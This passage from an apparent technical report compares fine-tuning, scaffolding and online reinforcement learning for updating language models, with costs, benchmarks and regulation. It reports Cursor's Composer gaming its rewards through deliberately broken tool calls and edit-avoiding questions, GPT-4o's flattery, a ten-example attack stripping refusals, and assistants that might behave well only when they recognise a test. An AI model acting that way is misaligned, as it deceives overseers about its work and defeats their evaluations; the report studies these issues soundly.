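Pinning a version only postpones the work. The business misses improvements in the meantime, and when the developer retires the old version, the business has to test a replacement on the developer's timetable. It can switch quickly if it has good regression tests. Without them, customers may notice changes in the model's behaviour before the business does.

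### Legal duties after a modification

Changing a model can also bring legal duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider under the EU's AI Act, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses, as a rule of thumb, more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Few updates come near that limit. For the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier cost example, a third of the original computation is 2.1×10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $5.8 million. Continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens uses a fiftieth of that computation. Although computation is easy to measure, it is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used a negligible amount, yet it removed most of the model's refusals.

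California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law sets no amount of computation for "substantially", so a small training run that greatly changed a model's behaviour could count, but developers also have more room to argue that a change doesn't count than they would under a fixed threshold.

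OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with both laws. It covers released models and, in some cases, models that OpenAI uses only internally, where the risk is that a model might evade oversight.

### What frozen weights do for oversight

These test results are useful only if the model stays the same for long enough. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from its users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, often truthfully. If the weights shift toward whatever satisfies users, the assistant gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. A report on its refusals would be out of date after six months.

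Testing the assistant continuously would not fully solve this, because it could learn from the tests and behave well only when it recognized one. The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and testing it again whenever it exceeds the limit. The experiments on narrow fine-tuning show that choosing a measure of drift would be difficult, because an assistant could stay close to its old behavior on most questions and still change badly on a few that matter.

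The usual reply is that a product's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. The same GPT-4o weights gave ten times as many misaligned answers with a coding prompt as without one, and OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's flattery on a Sunday night by changing only the instructions. Documents in the context can also supply dangerous knowledge that the weights lack, as with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. The number of copies running can matter too. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's researchers had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and cites this as one reason research use needs stricter controls than ordinary use.

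Keeping a model's weights frozen makes changes in its behavior easier to review and trace. A reviewer can compare a new system prompt with the old one line by line and delete a sentence that causes trouble. No one can yet read a change to billions of weights that way. While the weights stay the same, a sudden change in behavior must come from the prompts, tools, documents, serving software or users, so investigators have much less to check.

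Even so, some changes to the software deserve as much testing as new weights. Rewording a greeting is unlikely to matter much, but giving a model access to a company's email lets it do things it couldn't do in the original tests. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework calls for updates when new integrations raise risk, as well as when a model's capabilities change materially.

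## Changing the software around the model instead

People who argue for leaving the weights alone assume that scaffolding, the software around the model, can do much of what training would do. Scaffolding selects the model's input text, carries out the actions specified in its output, and can run the model as often as a task needs.

### What each part puts in the context

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant, "Can I still return the boots I bought in October?" The model has never read the shop's returns policy or the customer's order, so the software has to supply both. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, describe how a harness assembles the context:

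$$z = R(i, M, C)$$

Here $i$ is the request, along with its goal and any rules about the answer. $M$ is the store of past experience, and $C$ is the set of available tools and skills. The routing code $R$ selects the relevant parts of $M$ and $C$ and arranges them around the request. The result, $z$, is the context, which the model processes with the same weights it uses for any other text.

The shop might use a system prompt to tell the model to answer in two sentences and never promise a refund. Post-training has taught the model to follow instructions, so the prompt makes short, cautious replies more likely. A system prompt can replace fine-tuning for tone, format and house rules if the model can already behave as instructed.

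To supply facts, retrieval software compares the question with the shop's documents and adds the closest passages to the prompt, such as one that gives customers 60 days to return shoes. The model then takes the answer from the passage instead of from its weights. When the policy changes, an employee edits one document.

Memory files give the model a record of past experience, such as a note from an earlier conversation that this customer found the last pair too narrow. Agents that work for days rely on such files because their context fills up and the software has to clear it. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose written instructions and review formats all carried over when its project moved to different training software. It argues that any method of updating weights should have to preserve more of an agent's work than "a hierarchy that writes things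 down" does.

Tools can give a model new abilities without changing the model itself. The context describes each tool and the format for using it. If a customer asks when an order will arrive, for example, the model writes a request to look up the order, and the software runs the lookup and adds the result, a delivery date of October 14, to the context. The model then continues its answer using that date. A calculator can likewise replace training in arithmetic, though the model still has to call it when needed.

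Control code decides what happens after each run of the model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes two designs. In ReAct, the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. In Triframe, one run of the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The software then carries out only the highest-rated action. The shop could also have a second run check each reply against the policy before sending it. Control code can replace some of the training a model would need to plan and check its work, but it uses more computation for each answer.

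### The goblins in GPT-5.5

A system prompt can suppress a trained habit without removing it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using the creatures in metaphors.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time staff traced much of it to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. A system prompt for this personality included instructions to be a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

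The prompt was only part of the cause, because OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Reusing the models' own outputs as training examples can spread such a habit further. When staff searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

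OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and the creatures became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction discouraging mentions of them to the developer prompt of Codex, its coding agent.

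The instruction needed no new training run, but it works only while it is in the context. The habit remained in GPT-5.5's weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction so that users can bring the goblins back. OpenAI also had to notice the goblins before it could write an instruction about them, whereas removing the reward may prevent other habits that nobody has noticed. The new system prompt for GPT-4o in April 2025 was a similar stopgap.

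### What better software adds

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such gains. They reviewed methods such as tool use, prompting and scaffolding, and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. For the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier cost example, training with five times the compute would cost $87.5 million instead of $17.5 million. But they ran no experiments, and they counted fine-tuning a model to use a web browser as one of these methods, so their review doesn't show how much software can do when the weights are unchanged.

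More recent experiments keep the weights fixed. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues have a model write its own playbook for a type of task. The model attempts a task, and a second run of the same model draws lessons from the attempt. A third run turns the lessons into short entries, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. Each entry carries a count of how often it has helped or misled the model. The researchers tested the method on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email. It worked nearly as well without the correct answers as with them, because the software could detect whether the agent's code had run.

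Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, automated the design of the harness itself. They gave a coding agent the code, scores and full records of earlier harnesses and had it write better ones. A typical search tried about 60 harnesses in a few hours. The table compares the results of both projects with the best harness that each started from, or with no retrieval in the case of mathematics:

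| Task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating simulated apps | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 59.4% |
| Predicting criminal charges, diseases and chemical ingredients | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics, with similar solved problems retrieved | Average of five models | 34.1% | 38.8% |
| Command-line tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7% | 37.6% |
| Command-line tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 76.4% |

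The mathematics result is encouraging because four of the five models played no part in the search. The command-line results are weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, and the gain for Opus 4.6 was one or two tasks. *SoL-Pi* (2026), another project that searches for better harnesses, cites a study that found limited gains on new tasks and warned that searching and testing on the same tasks can exaggerate improvements.

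### Finished coding tools are hard to tell apart

Public test results suggest that the choice of harness greatly affects a model's score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On the command-line tasks above, Opus 4.6's scores ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 81.8% in a tool called ForgeCode, though Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the top score from ForgeCode's public code.

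But scores also vary between identical runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal, single-tool mini-SWE-agent), then repeated many of the runs unchanged. In the median comparison, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest repairs, the same share as repeating a run in the same harness. On a larger set, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 percentage points.

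The choice of harness did affect scores for some models. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue responses cut off at a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

Other comparisons found similarly small differences:

- METR measures the length of task that a model can complete. Claude Code was no better than ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex was no better than Triframe for GPT-5.
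- *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave models chains of coding requests. Between 67% and 90% of the chains had the same result in a different harness.
- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three harnesses. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and the choice of harness 0.3%.

The harness affected token use more than success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the number of tokens used per solved task varied 40-fold, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

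Scaffolding seems to help most when it gives a model information it lacks or repairs a faulty connection. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% on a test when barely connected to it and 73.4% when connected properly. Once these basics work, more elaborate software adds little for a model that can already do the task.

### More reliable or more capable

A higher score can mean that a model succeeds more often at tasks it could already do occasionally, or that it can do new ones. To distinguish between the two, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, gave models up to 128 attempts at each task. Repeated attempts reveal rare successes. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Raising its success rate to 50% increases the chance of success by 45 percentage points on a single attempt,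 but the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises by less than 4 points.

That is roughly what happened when GPT-OSS-20B predicted criminal charges in 100 cases. An optimized harness raised its score by 25 points on a single attempt but by only 3 over 64 attempts. The model had solved 53 cases at least once with the original harness, and it solved 49 of those and 7 others with the new one. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 16 points lower than the small model with the optimized harness on a single attempt, but 4 points higher over 64.

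The same limit appeared on harder questions that combine several facts. Within 128 attempts, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model solved 71% of them with the original harness and 71% to 73% with the optimized ones. A 32-billion-weight model solved 78% with the original harness. The gain in reliability is still valuable because most users see only the first attempt, but it rarely replaces a stronger model on the hardest tasks.

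### When a long prompt costs more than training

Fine-tuning has a one-time cost, whereas a long prompt adds to the cost of every call. Let $F$ be the cost of fine-tuning, $L$ the number of prompt tokens it makes unnecessary, and $p$ the price per token. The two options cost the same after $N$ calls, where

$$N = \frac{F}{L\,p}$$

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the price of Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor, at $0.50 per million input tokens. At that price, a 10,000-token playbook adds half a cent to each call. Composer 2.5 is based on an open model called Kimi K2.5, and Thinking Machines Lab charges $4.84 per million tokens to train the related Kimi K2.6. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would therefore cost about $48, the same as including the playbook in roughly 9,700 calls.

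Most providers charge less for text that their servers have recently processed, because they can reuse the saved calculations. At Composer 2.5's price of $0.20 per million cached tokens, break-even comes after about 24,000 calls. An agent sends its context again at every step, so at 50 steps per task it would reach break-even in fewer than 500 tasks.

The savings also depend on the size of the discount for cached tokens. When Zhang and colleagues tested their playbooks with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. At Composer 2.5's smaller discount, the same reuse would cut it by about 55%.

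The cost of preparing the training data changes the break-even point much more. In the earlier example, having a model write 10,000 training examples and a person check them cost about $8,100. Including this moves break-even to about 4.1 million calls at the cached price. The company would also have to train again whenever it changed the base model. Fine-tuning saves money on a stable task with very heavy use, provided the trained model does the task as well without the playbook and costs the same to run. For most other tasks, the prompt is cheaper.

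### Where the context falls short

Adding text to the context can make answers worse. A model "attends well to only a limited amount of context", according to *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), so software should filter and condense material first. When Lee and colleagues gave a model all the available examples instead of 32, its accuracy fell on seven of nine classification tasks. Their best harness for predicting charges, diseases and chemical ingredients used 11,400 tokens of added context, while the less accurate playbook method used 50,800.

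Condensing an agent's memory can also lower its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that rewrote its entire memory after each task. In one step, the memory shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same model had scored with no memory. Their own method avoids this by adding and revising separate entries.

Retrieval depends on the search finding the right document. For one question in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the model had to find out who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched twice, the second time with a reworded version of the question, and missed the page on the producer, George Litto, in all 128 attempts. A revised harness, which used a name from the first search in its second query, found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. The single search in the WikiBigEdit experiment had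 the same weakness. In mathematics, retrieving the one solved problem that seemed most similar lowered the scores of three of the five models Lee and colleagues tested.

*Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) warns that misleading notes can also stay in memory and spread errors each time the software retrieves them. The risk is greatest when an agent can't tell whether it succeeded. On a test of labeling financial terms, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without a playbook. When it built one during the test, its score rose to 76.7% if it received the correct answers afterward and fell to 67.3% if it didn't.

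The context may also contradict what a model learned in training. Suppose a retrieved notice sharply lowers the recommended dose of a familiar medicine. The model could answer from the notice or from the many older texts it learned from. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models readily gave up false claims that came from a prompt. If they give up true ones as readily, one objection from a user could bring back the old dose.

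### Scaffolding can lose old abilities

Levine and colleagues argued in 2022 that a frozen model cannot forget, but changing the software around it can still make the system lose skills. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) started with an agent made of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a small harness, which completed 82% of a sample of software repairs. An automated method improved the harness until the agent completed 94%. They then used the same method to adapt that harness to adding new features, and after five rounds the agent completed only 32% of the original repairs. When they instead adapted harnesses from repairing software to writing tests, the agents could do almost none of the repairs.

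New rules that suited only the new task were the main cause, involved in 87.1% of the tasks that had started to fail. For example, a test written to expose a bug should fail on the faulty code, so one harness gained a rule that blocked any submission whose test passed. Another harness, adapted from writing tests to repairing code, gained a rule that required a repair to the source code, which interfered with writing tests.

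A developer can fix this kind of forgetting by deleting the rule, or keep both harnesses and choose one for each task. The automated methods also made their changes without checking the old tasks.

Kang and colleagues tested such a check. Their software accepts a change to the harness only if performance on the current task improves and no more than a set number of previously solved cases fail. They tried it with Qwen3.5-9B on six kinds of household task in a simulated home:

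| Harness | Final average success | Average loss from each task's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Never changed | 47.1% | not applicable |
| Changed, any number of old cases may fail | 63.0% | 10.9% |
| Changed, no old case may fail | 61.7% | 2.6% |

The strict rule prevented about three quarters of the forgetting and reduced overall success only slightly. Some forgetting remained because the check covered only a sample of old cases. An existing memory method, MemRL, did almost as well, with 60.7% success and a loss of 1.8%.

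### Prompts and training on the same tasks

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), published in July, compared several ways of updating the same model, Qwen3-8B. Its researchers tested eight methods, six of which produced the clearest contrasts:

- GEPA rewrites the system prompt, tests the new versions and keeps the best.
- ACE is the playbook method from *Agentic Context Engineering*.
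- SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
- SDFT fine-tunes the model while keeping its predictions close to those of its previous version, an approach known as self-distillation.
- SDPO trains on pairs of the model's own better and worse answers. The paper groups it with SDFT as a distillation method.
- GRPO is a form of online reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable.

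The other two methods, which compress material into a small trained component or adjust weights temporarily for each input, mostly failed to help the model learn new tasks.

The first test covered tool use, finance and biology in turn, with 500 training examples each. GEPA adapted fastest, raising performance on finance by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. ACE showed a milder form of the same pattern. SDFT was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. However, each subject required a different answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero, so some of GEPA's loss may have come from instructions about format. A developer could also avoid the loss by keeping a separate prompt for each subject.

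The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers trained the model on 500 changes from each of three periods, then tested it on both changed and unchanged facts. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the correct one. GEPA reached the highest score on changed facts, 0.24 in the last period, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. With SDFT, the model struggled to learn the changes, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Among the methods that changed weights, GRPO taught the model the new facts best and did little harm to its answers on unchanged ones.

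A cleaner version of the test weakens part of that result. Many of the Wikipedia edits had changed only formatting or wording, so the researchers removed them. They also gave partial credit for partly correct answers. On this version, SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts, though it still failed to learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO both made small gains, scoring about 0.22 in the last period compared with 0.17 for the original model.

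The training setup may also explain some of the weight updates' trouble. SFT used one question and answer per fact, in a single pass of about 16 training steps. Experiments by O'Neill and colleagues had already shown that a model needs varied examples to use a new fact well.

In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. The reports contain little information about future share prices, and GRPO got worse at the task, probably because it rewarded lucky guesses. GEPA added generic financial advice to its prompt, and ACE improved on past years but not on future ones. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. But there were only 50 test reports per year, so random guessing would score that high on a single year about 6% of the time.

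The last test involved linked actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. With an ACE playbook, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. An 8-billion-weight model went from zero to 40.0% after fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts. Success fell steeply for longer chains, and the fine-tuned model completed 6.7% of those with ten steps. Since the two methods were tested on different models, the results don't show which works better.

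The researchers conclude that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient for most kinds of change. Their results support this for prompts that software keeps rewriting, at least with one small model that was not allowed to reason before answering. But none of the eight methods looked up changed facts in a searchable store, the approach that did best by a wide margin on WikiBigEdit. Training was also cheap, with each stage taking at most an hour on eight H100s, or about $32 at the rental price used earlier.

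### Models trained for their software

Developers increasingly train a model and its scaffolding together. To make Composer 2.5, Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on code and then used reinforcement learning inside a simulated copy of its own coding harness. When the model used the wrong tool, the training software added a hint about better ones to the context and then trained the model on the corrected output. Advice that had worked in a prompt thus became part of the weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding tests, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

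Alex Zhang (2026) expects the distinction between model and scaffolding to fade. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Zhang describes software that lets a model call itself repeatedly to work through very long texts, and proposes training models to work this way.

Training a model for one harness can make it depend on that harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models varied far less. A company with such a model may have to retrain it after a major change to the harness, which removes much of the advantage of changing the software instead of the model.

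## Models whose weights are updated while in use

Cursor trains its Composer model on what its customers do and can replace the weights behind the product every five hours. Released models usually stay the same for months, and Composer is the clearest exception.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

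1. Customers work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor's software records how they respond to what it does.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the weights to make the rewarded behavior more likely.
4. Automated tests, including the company's own CursorBench, check that nothing important has got worse.
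5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting data from that one.

Cursor has cut the usual cycle of training, testing and release from months to hours. At full speed, this would produce 33 versions a week. Each version's weights still stay fixed while people use it, so no single conversation changes them.

Training on real customers is useful because they are hard to imitate. Developers normally train coding models in simulated environments, which can reproduce a computer very closely but are much less convincing at imitating a programmer who changes their mind or gives vague instructions.

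Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. With the new training, the agent's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The first two figures probably measure much the same behavior that the training rewarded, a weakness shared by OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering version of GPT-4o. But a programmer who leaves an edit in place has usually had to run the code, so a kept edit is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up.

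Gains this small are also hard to detect without a lot of data. If customers originally kept 70% of edits, a tester would need about 13,000 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.28% relative improvement at the usual significance level. One programmer making 100 edits a day would take more than eight months to produce both sets. Jackson and colleagues likewise found that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches.

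### Learning when to say nothing

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

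$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training therefore favors showing a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The weights change in the direction given by the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $R$ is the reward for one action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes that action. The average $\mathbb{E}$ must be over actions the current model takes. After one update, the old records come from a different model, so Cursor releases checkpoints quickly to collect new ones. For Tab, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

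The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The model mostly learned to withhold suggestions that programmers would have rejected. If programmers used to accept 25 out of 100 suggestions, for example, they would now accept about 25 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54.

### How Composer gamed its rewards

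Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and rewrites code, so it has many more ways to earn a reward without completing its task. Jackson and colleagues describe two that Cursor had to fix.

The first came from broken tool calls. When Composer wrote an invalid request to a tool, the software dropped that example from the training data. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing. Training therefore made Composer more likely to write deliberately broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor stopped this by counting broken calls as failures.

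The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the customer a question instead. Some questions are useful, but a quirk in the reward function kept pushing Composer away from editing, and the share of responses with edits began to drop steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab, by contrast, was meant to have the option of doing nothing for a reward of zero.

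Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely in real use than in a simulation but also easier to catch, because customers with work to do will object. Customers would object to a broken tool call, but they are less likely to object to harmful behavior that they like. GPT-4o's users, for example, rated flattery highly, so their feedback would not have exposed it.

### What one customer can teach it

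The method suits Cursor's business unusually well because the company has one main product and its customers usually react to an edit within an hour. Its customers also all use the same weights, so the company can train one model on all their responses and still process their requests together in large batches. Jackson and colleagues expect slower feedback as agents take on longer tasks, although a judgment of finished work should be clearer than one of a single edit.

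None of this shows that a model can learn a particular customer's facts. Suppose an engineer rejects an edit because her company stores prices in cents. The reward records that the edit failed, but not why, and the next customer's company may store prices in dollars. Averaging over thousands of customers cancels out these conflicting signals. Adding a line about the price format to the project's instruction file would solve the problem immediately.

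Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for individual organizations, which would avoid some of this averaging. But each version would have far less data to learn from, and the updates may damage the model. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill, who worked on the twenty-fact experiment at Baseten, said on a panel in September 2026 that a model loses general abilities after hundreds of small updates for one company or task, with either supervised fine-tuning or distillation. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more of these abilities but adds little new knowledge. At five hours per update, Cursor would make a hundred updates in about three weeks, so its choice of reinforcement learning probably matters a good deal.

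### Methods still in research

Researchers are trying to get past these limits in several ways. The main methods differ in which numbers they change and how often:

| Method | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | All the weights or an adapter | After each batch of experience |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A few slots in a large memory layer | After each batch of new text |
| Fast-Slow Training | The prompt and the weights | The prompt quickly, the weights slowly |
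| Test-time training, as in Titans | A small memory network | While the model reads |
| Nested Learning, as in HOPE | Most of the network | At a different rate for each part |

**Self-distillation** uses the model as its own teacher. The model answers a question, and then a copy of it sees extra information, such as an error message or a worked solution. Training moves the model's predictions toward those of the better-informed copy:

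$$L = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the model's own answer up to token $t$, and $c$ is the extra information that only the teacher sees. Suppose a program fails because a function called "load" is now called "open_file". The model gives the new name a probability of 0.9 with the error message in its context and 0.1 without it. The loss is therefore large at that token, whereas a single reward for the whole program would not identify where the mistake was.

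*Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, 2026) presents self-distillation as a way to learn continually from real data that nobody has specially prepared. The evidence so far is mixed. In the twenty-fact experiment, self-distillation preserved more of the earlier facts than training on answers the teacher wrote, but fewer than ordinary training on varied examples. In the July 2026 comparison, it preserved old skills well but failed to teach changed facts.

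**Sparse memory fine-tuning** limits each update to a small part of the network. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with a layer containing a very large number of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. Their software chooses which slots to train with a score borrowed from search engines:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{B+1}{b_i+1}$$

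The first part is slot $i$'s share of the memory lookups that the new text causes. In the second part, $B$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $b_i$ is how many of them use that slot. If two slots each account for 1% of lookups in the new text, but 900 of 1,000 ordinary batches use the first and 10 use the second, the second scores about 43 times higher. The software trains only the high-scoring slots.

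Full fine-tuning on new facts lowered the model's score on a standard set of general questions by 89%. LoRA lowered it by 71% and sparse memory fine-tuning by 11%, although the model learned the new facts equally well with all three. Sparse memory fine-tuning addresses interference because its updates avoid changing weights that the model uses for most other text. But it requires a model with a memory layer, so a developer can't simply apply it to an ordinary one.

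Lin has since cofounded the company Engram with Dan Biderman, who led the study that found LoRA learns less and forgets less. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with the two founders, quotes the company's website: "Our models are always training." In the interview, Lin argues that a poor understanding of new and changing situations now limits models more than a lack of raw intelligence does.

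**Fast-Slow Training** splits learning between the prompt and the weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, ICML 2026) treats the prompt as a set of "fast" weights that software can rewrite using written feedback. Reinforcement learning changes the real weights more slowly. If a task requires dates in an unusual format, for example, the prompt can state the rule, so it doesn't have to be trained into the weights.

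On reasoning tasks, the combined method needed as little as a third of the training examples that reinforcement learning alone did, and it reached a higher final score. The model's outputs also stayed closer to the original's, with up to 70% less KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that this measure predicts much of a model's forgetting, and the new models did forget less. They also learned a second task better after the first. When the tasks kept changing during training, reinforcement learning alone stalled, while the combined method went on learning each new one. The figures of a third and 70% are best cases, and the finished model still needs its prompt. Even so, the results are good evidence that prompts and training can complement each other.

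### Networks that learn as they read

Test-time training goes further by changing weights while the model processes its input. The best-known example is Titans, which Google researchers published at the end of 2024. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that Titans adds a small memory network to a language model. As the model reads, the memory network practices producing the right value $v$ for each key $k$. Leaving out a momentum term, its update is

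$$M_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)M_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla\lVert M(k)-v\rVert^2$$

The gradient is large when the input is surprising, meaning the memory's prediction was far off. The number $\alpha$ makes old memories fade. Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0, the key and value are both 1, $\eta$ is 0.25 and $\alpha$ is 0. The first time the pair appears, the weight moves to 0.5, and the second time to 0.75. Each repetition is less surprising and causes a smaller change. Ordinary training before release determines how the network forms keys and values, and how fast it stores and forgets them.

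A standard model keeps a record of every token in its context, which grows with the text, while the Titans memory stays the same size. On a test that requires combining facts scattered through a very long text, a fine-tuned version of Titans was still more than 90% accurate at a million tokens. But the memory mainly replaces a long context. What it learns is lost at the end of the session unless the operator saves the changed memory for each user, which means running private weights and losing the batching described earlier.

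HOPE, from the same researchers, applies the idea to nearly the whole network. In their Nested Learning framework (2025), a standard model learns at only two speeds: attention adapts to every new token, and the weights never change after training. HOPE adds speeds in between. Over a text of 100,000 tokens, a block that updated every 1,000 tokens would change 100 times, one that updated every 10,000 would change ten times, and one that updated every 100,000 would change once. The fast blocks can pick up new material while the slow ones preserve older learning.

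In one experiment, models had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material, from text in their context. An ordinary model lost most of its ability to translate Manchu after learning Kalamang. A version with three update speeds scored nearly as well as it did when learning only one language. After fine-tuning, HOPE also stayed above 90% on the scattered-facts test at 10 million tokens. Standard attention still did better on simple recall from short texts.

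Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu pointed out that people still have to supply neatly prepared data, and that it's hard to tell which part of a system is at fault when several parts learn at once. HOPE's tests didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in a real setting. Ali Behrouz, who led the work, said "I doubt that" when asked whether it was enough to solve continual learning.

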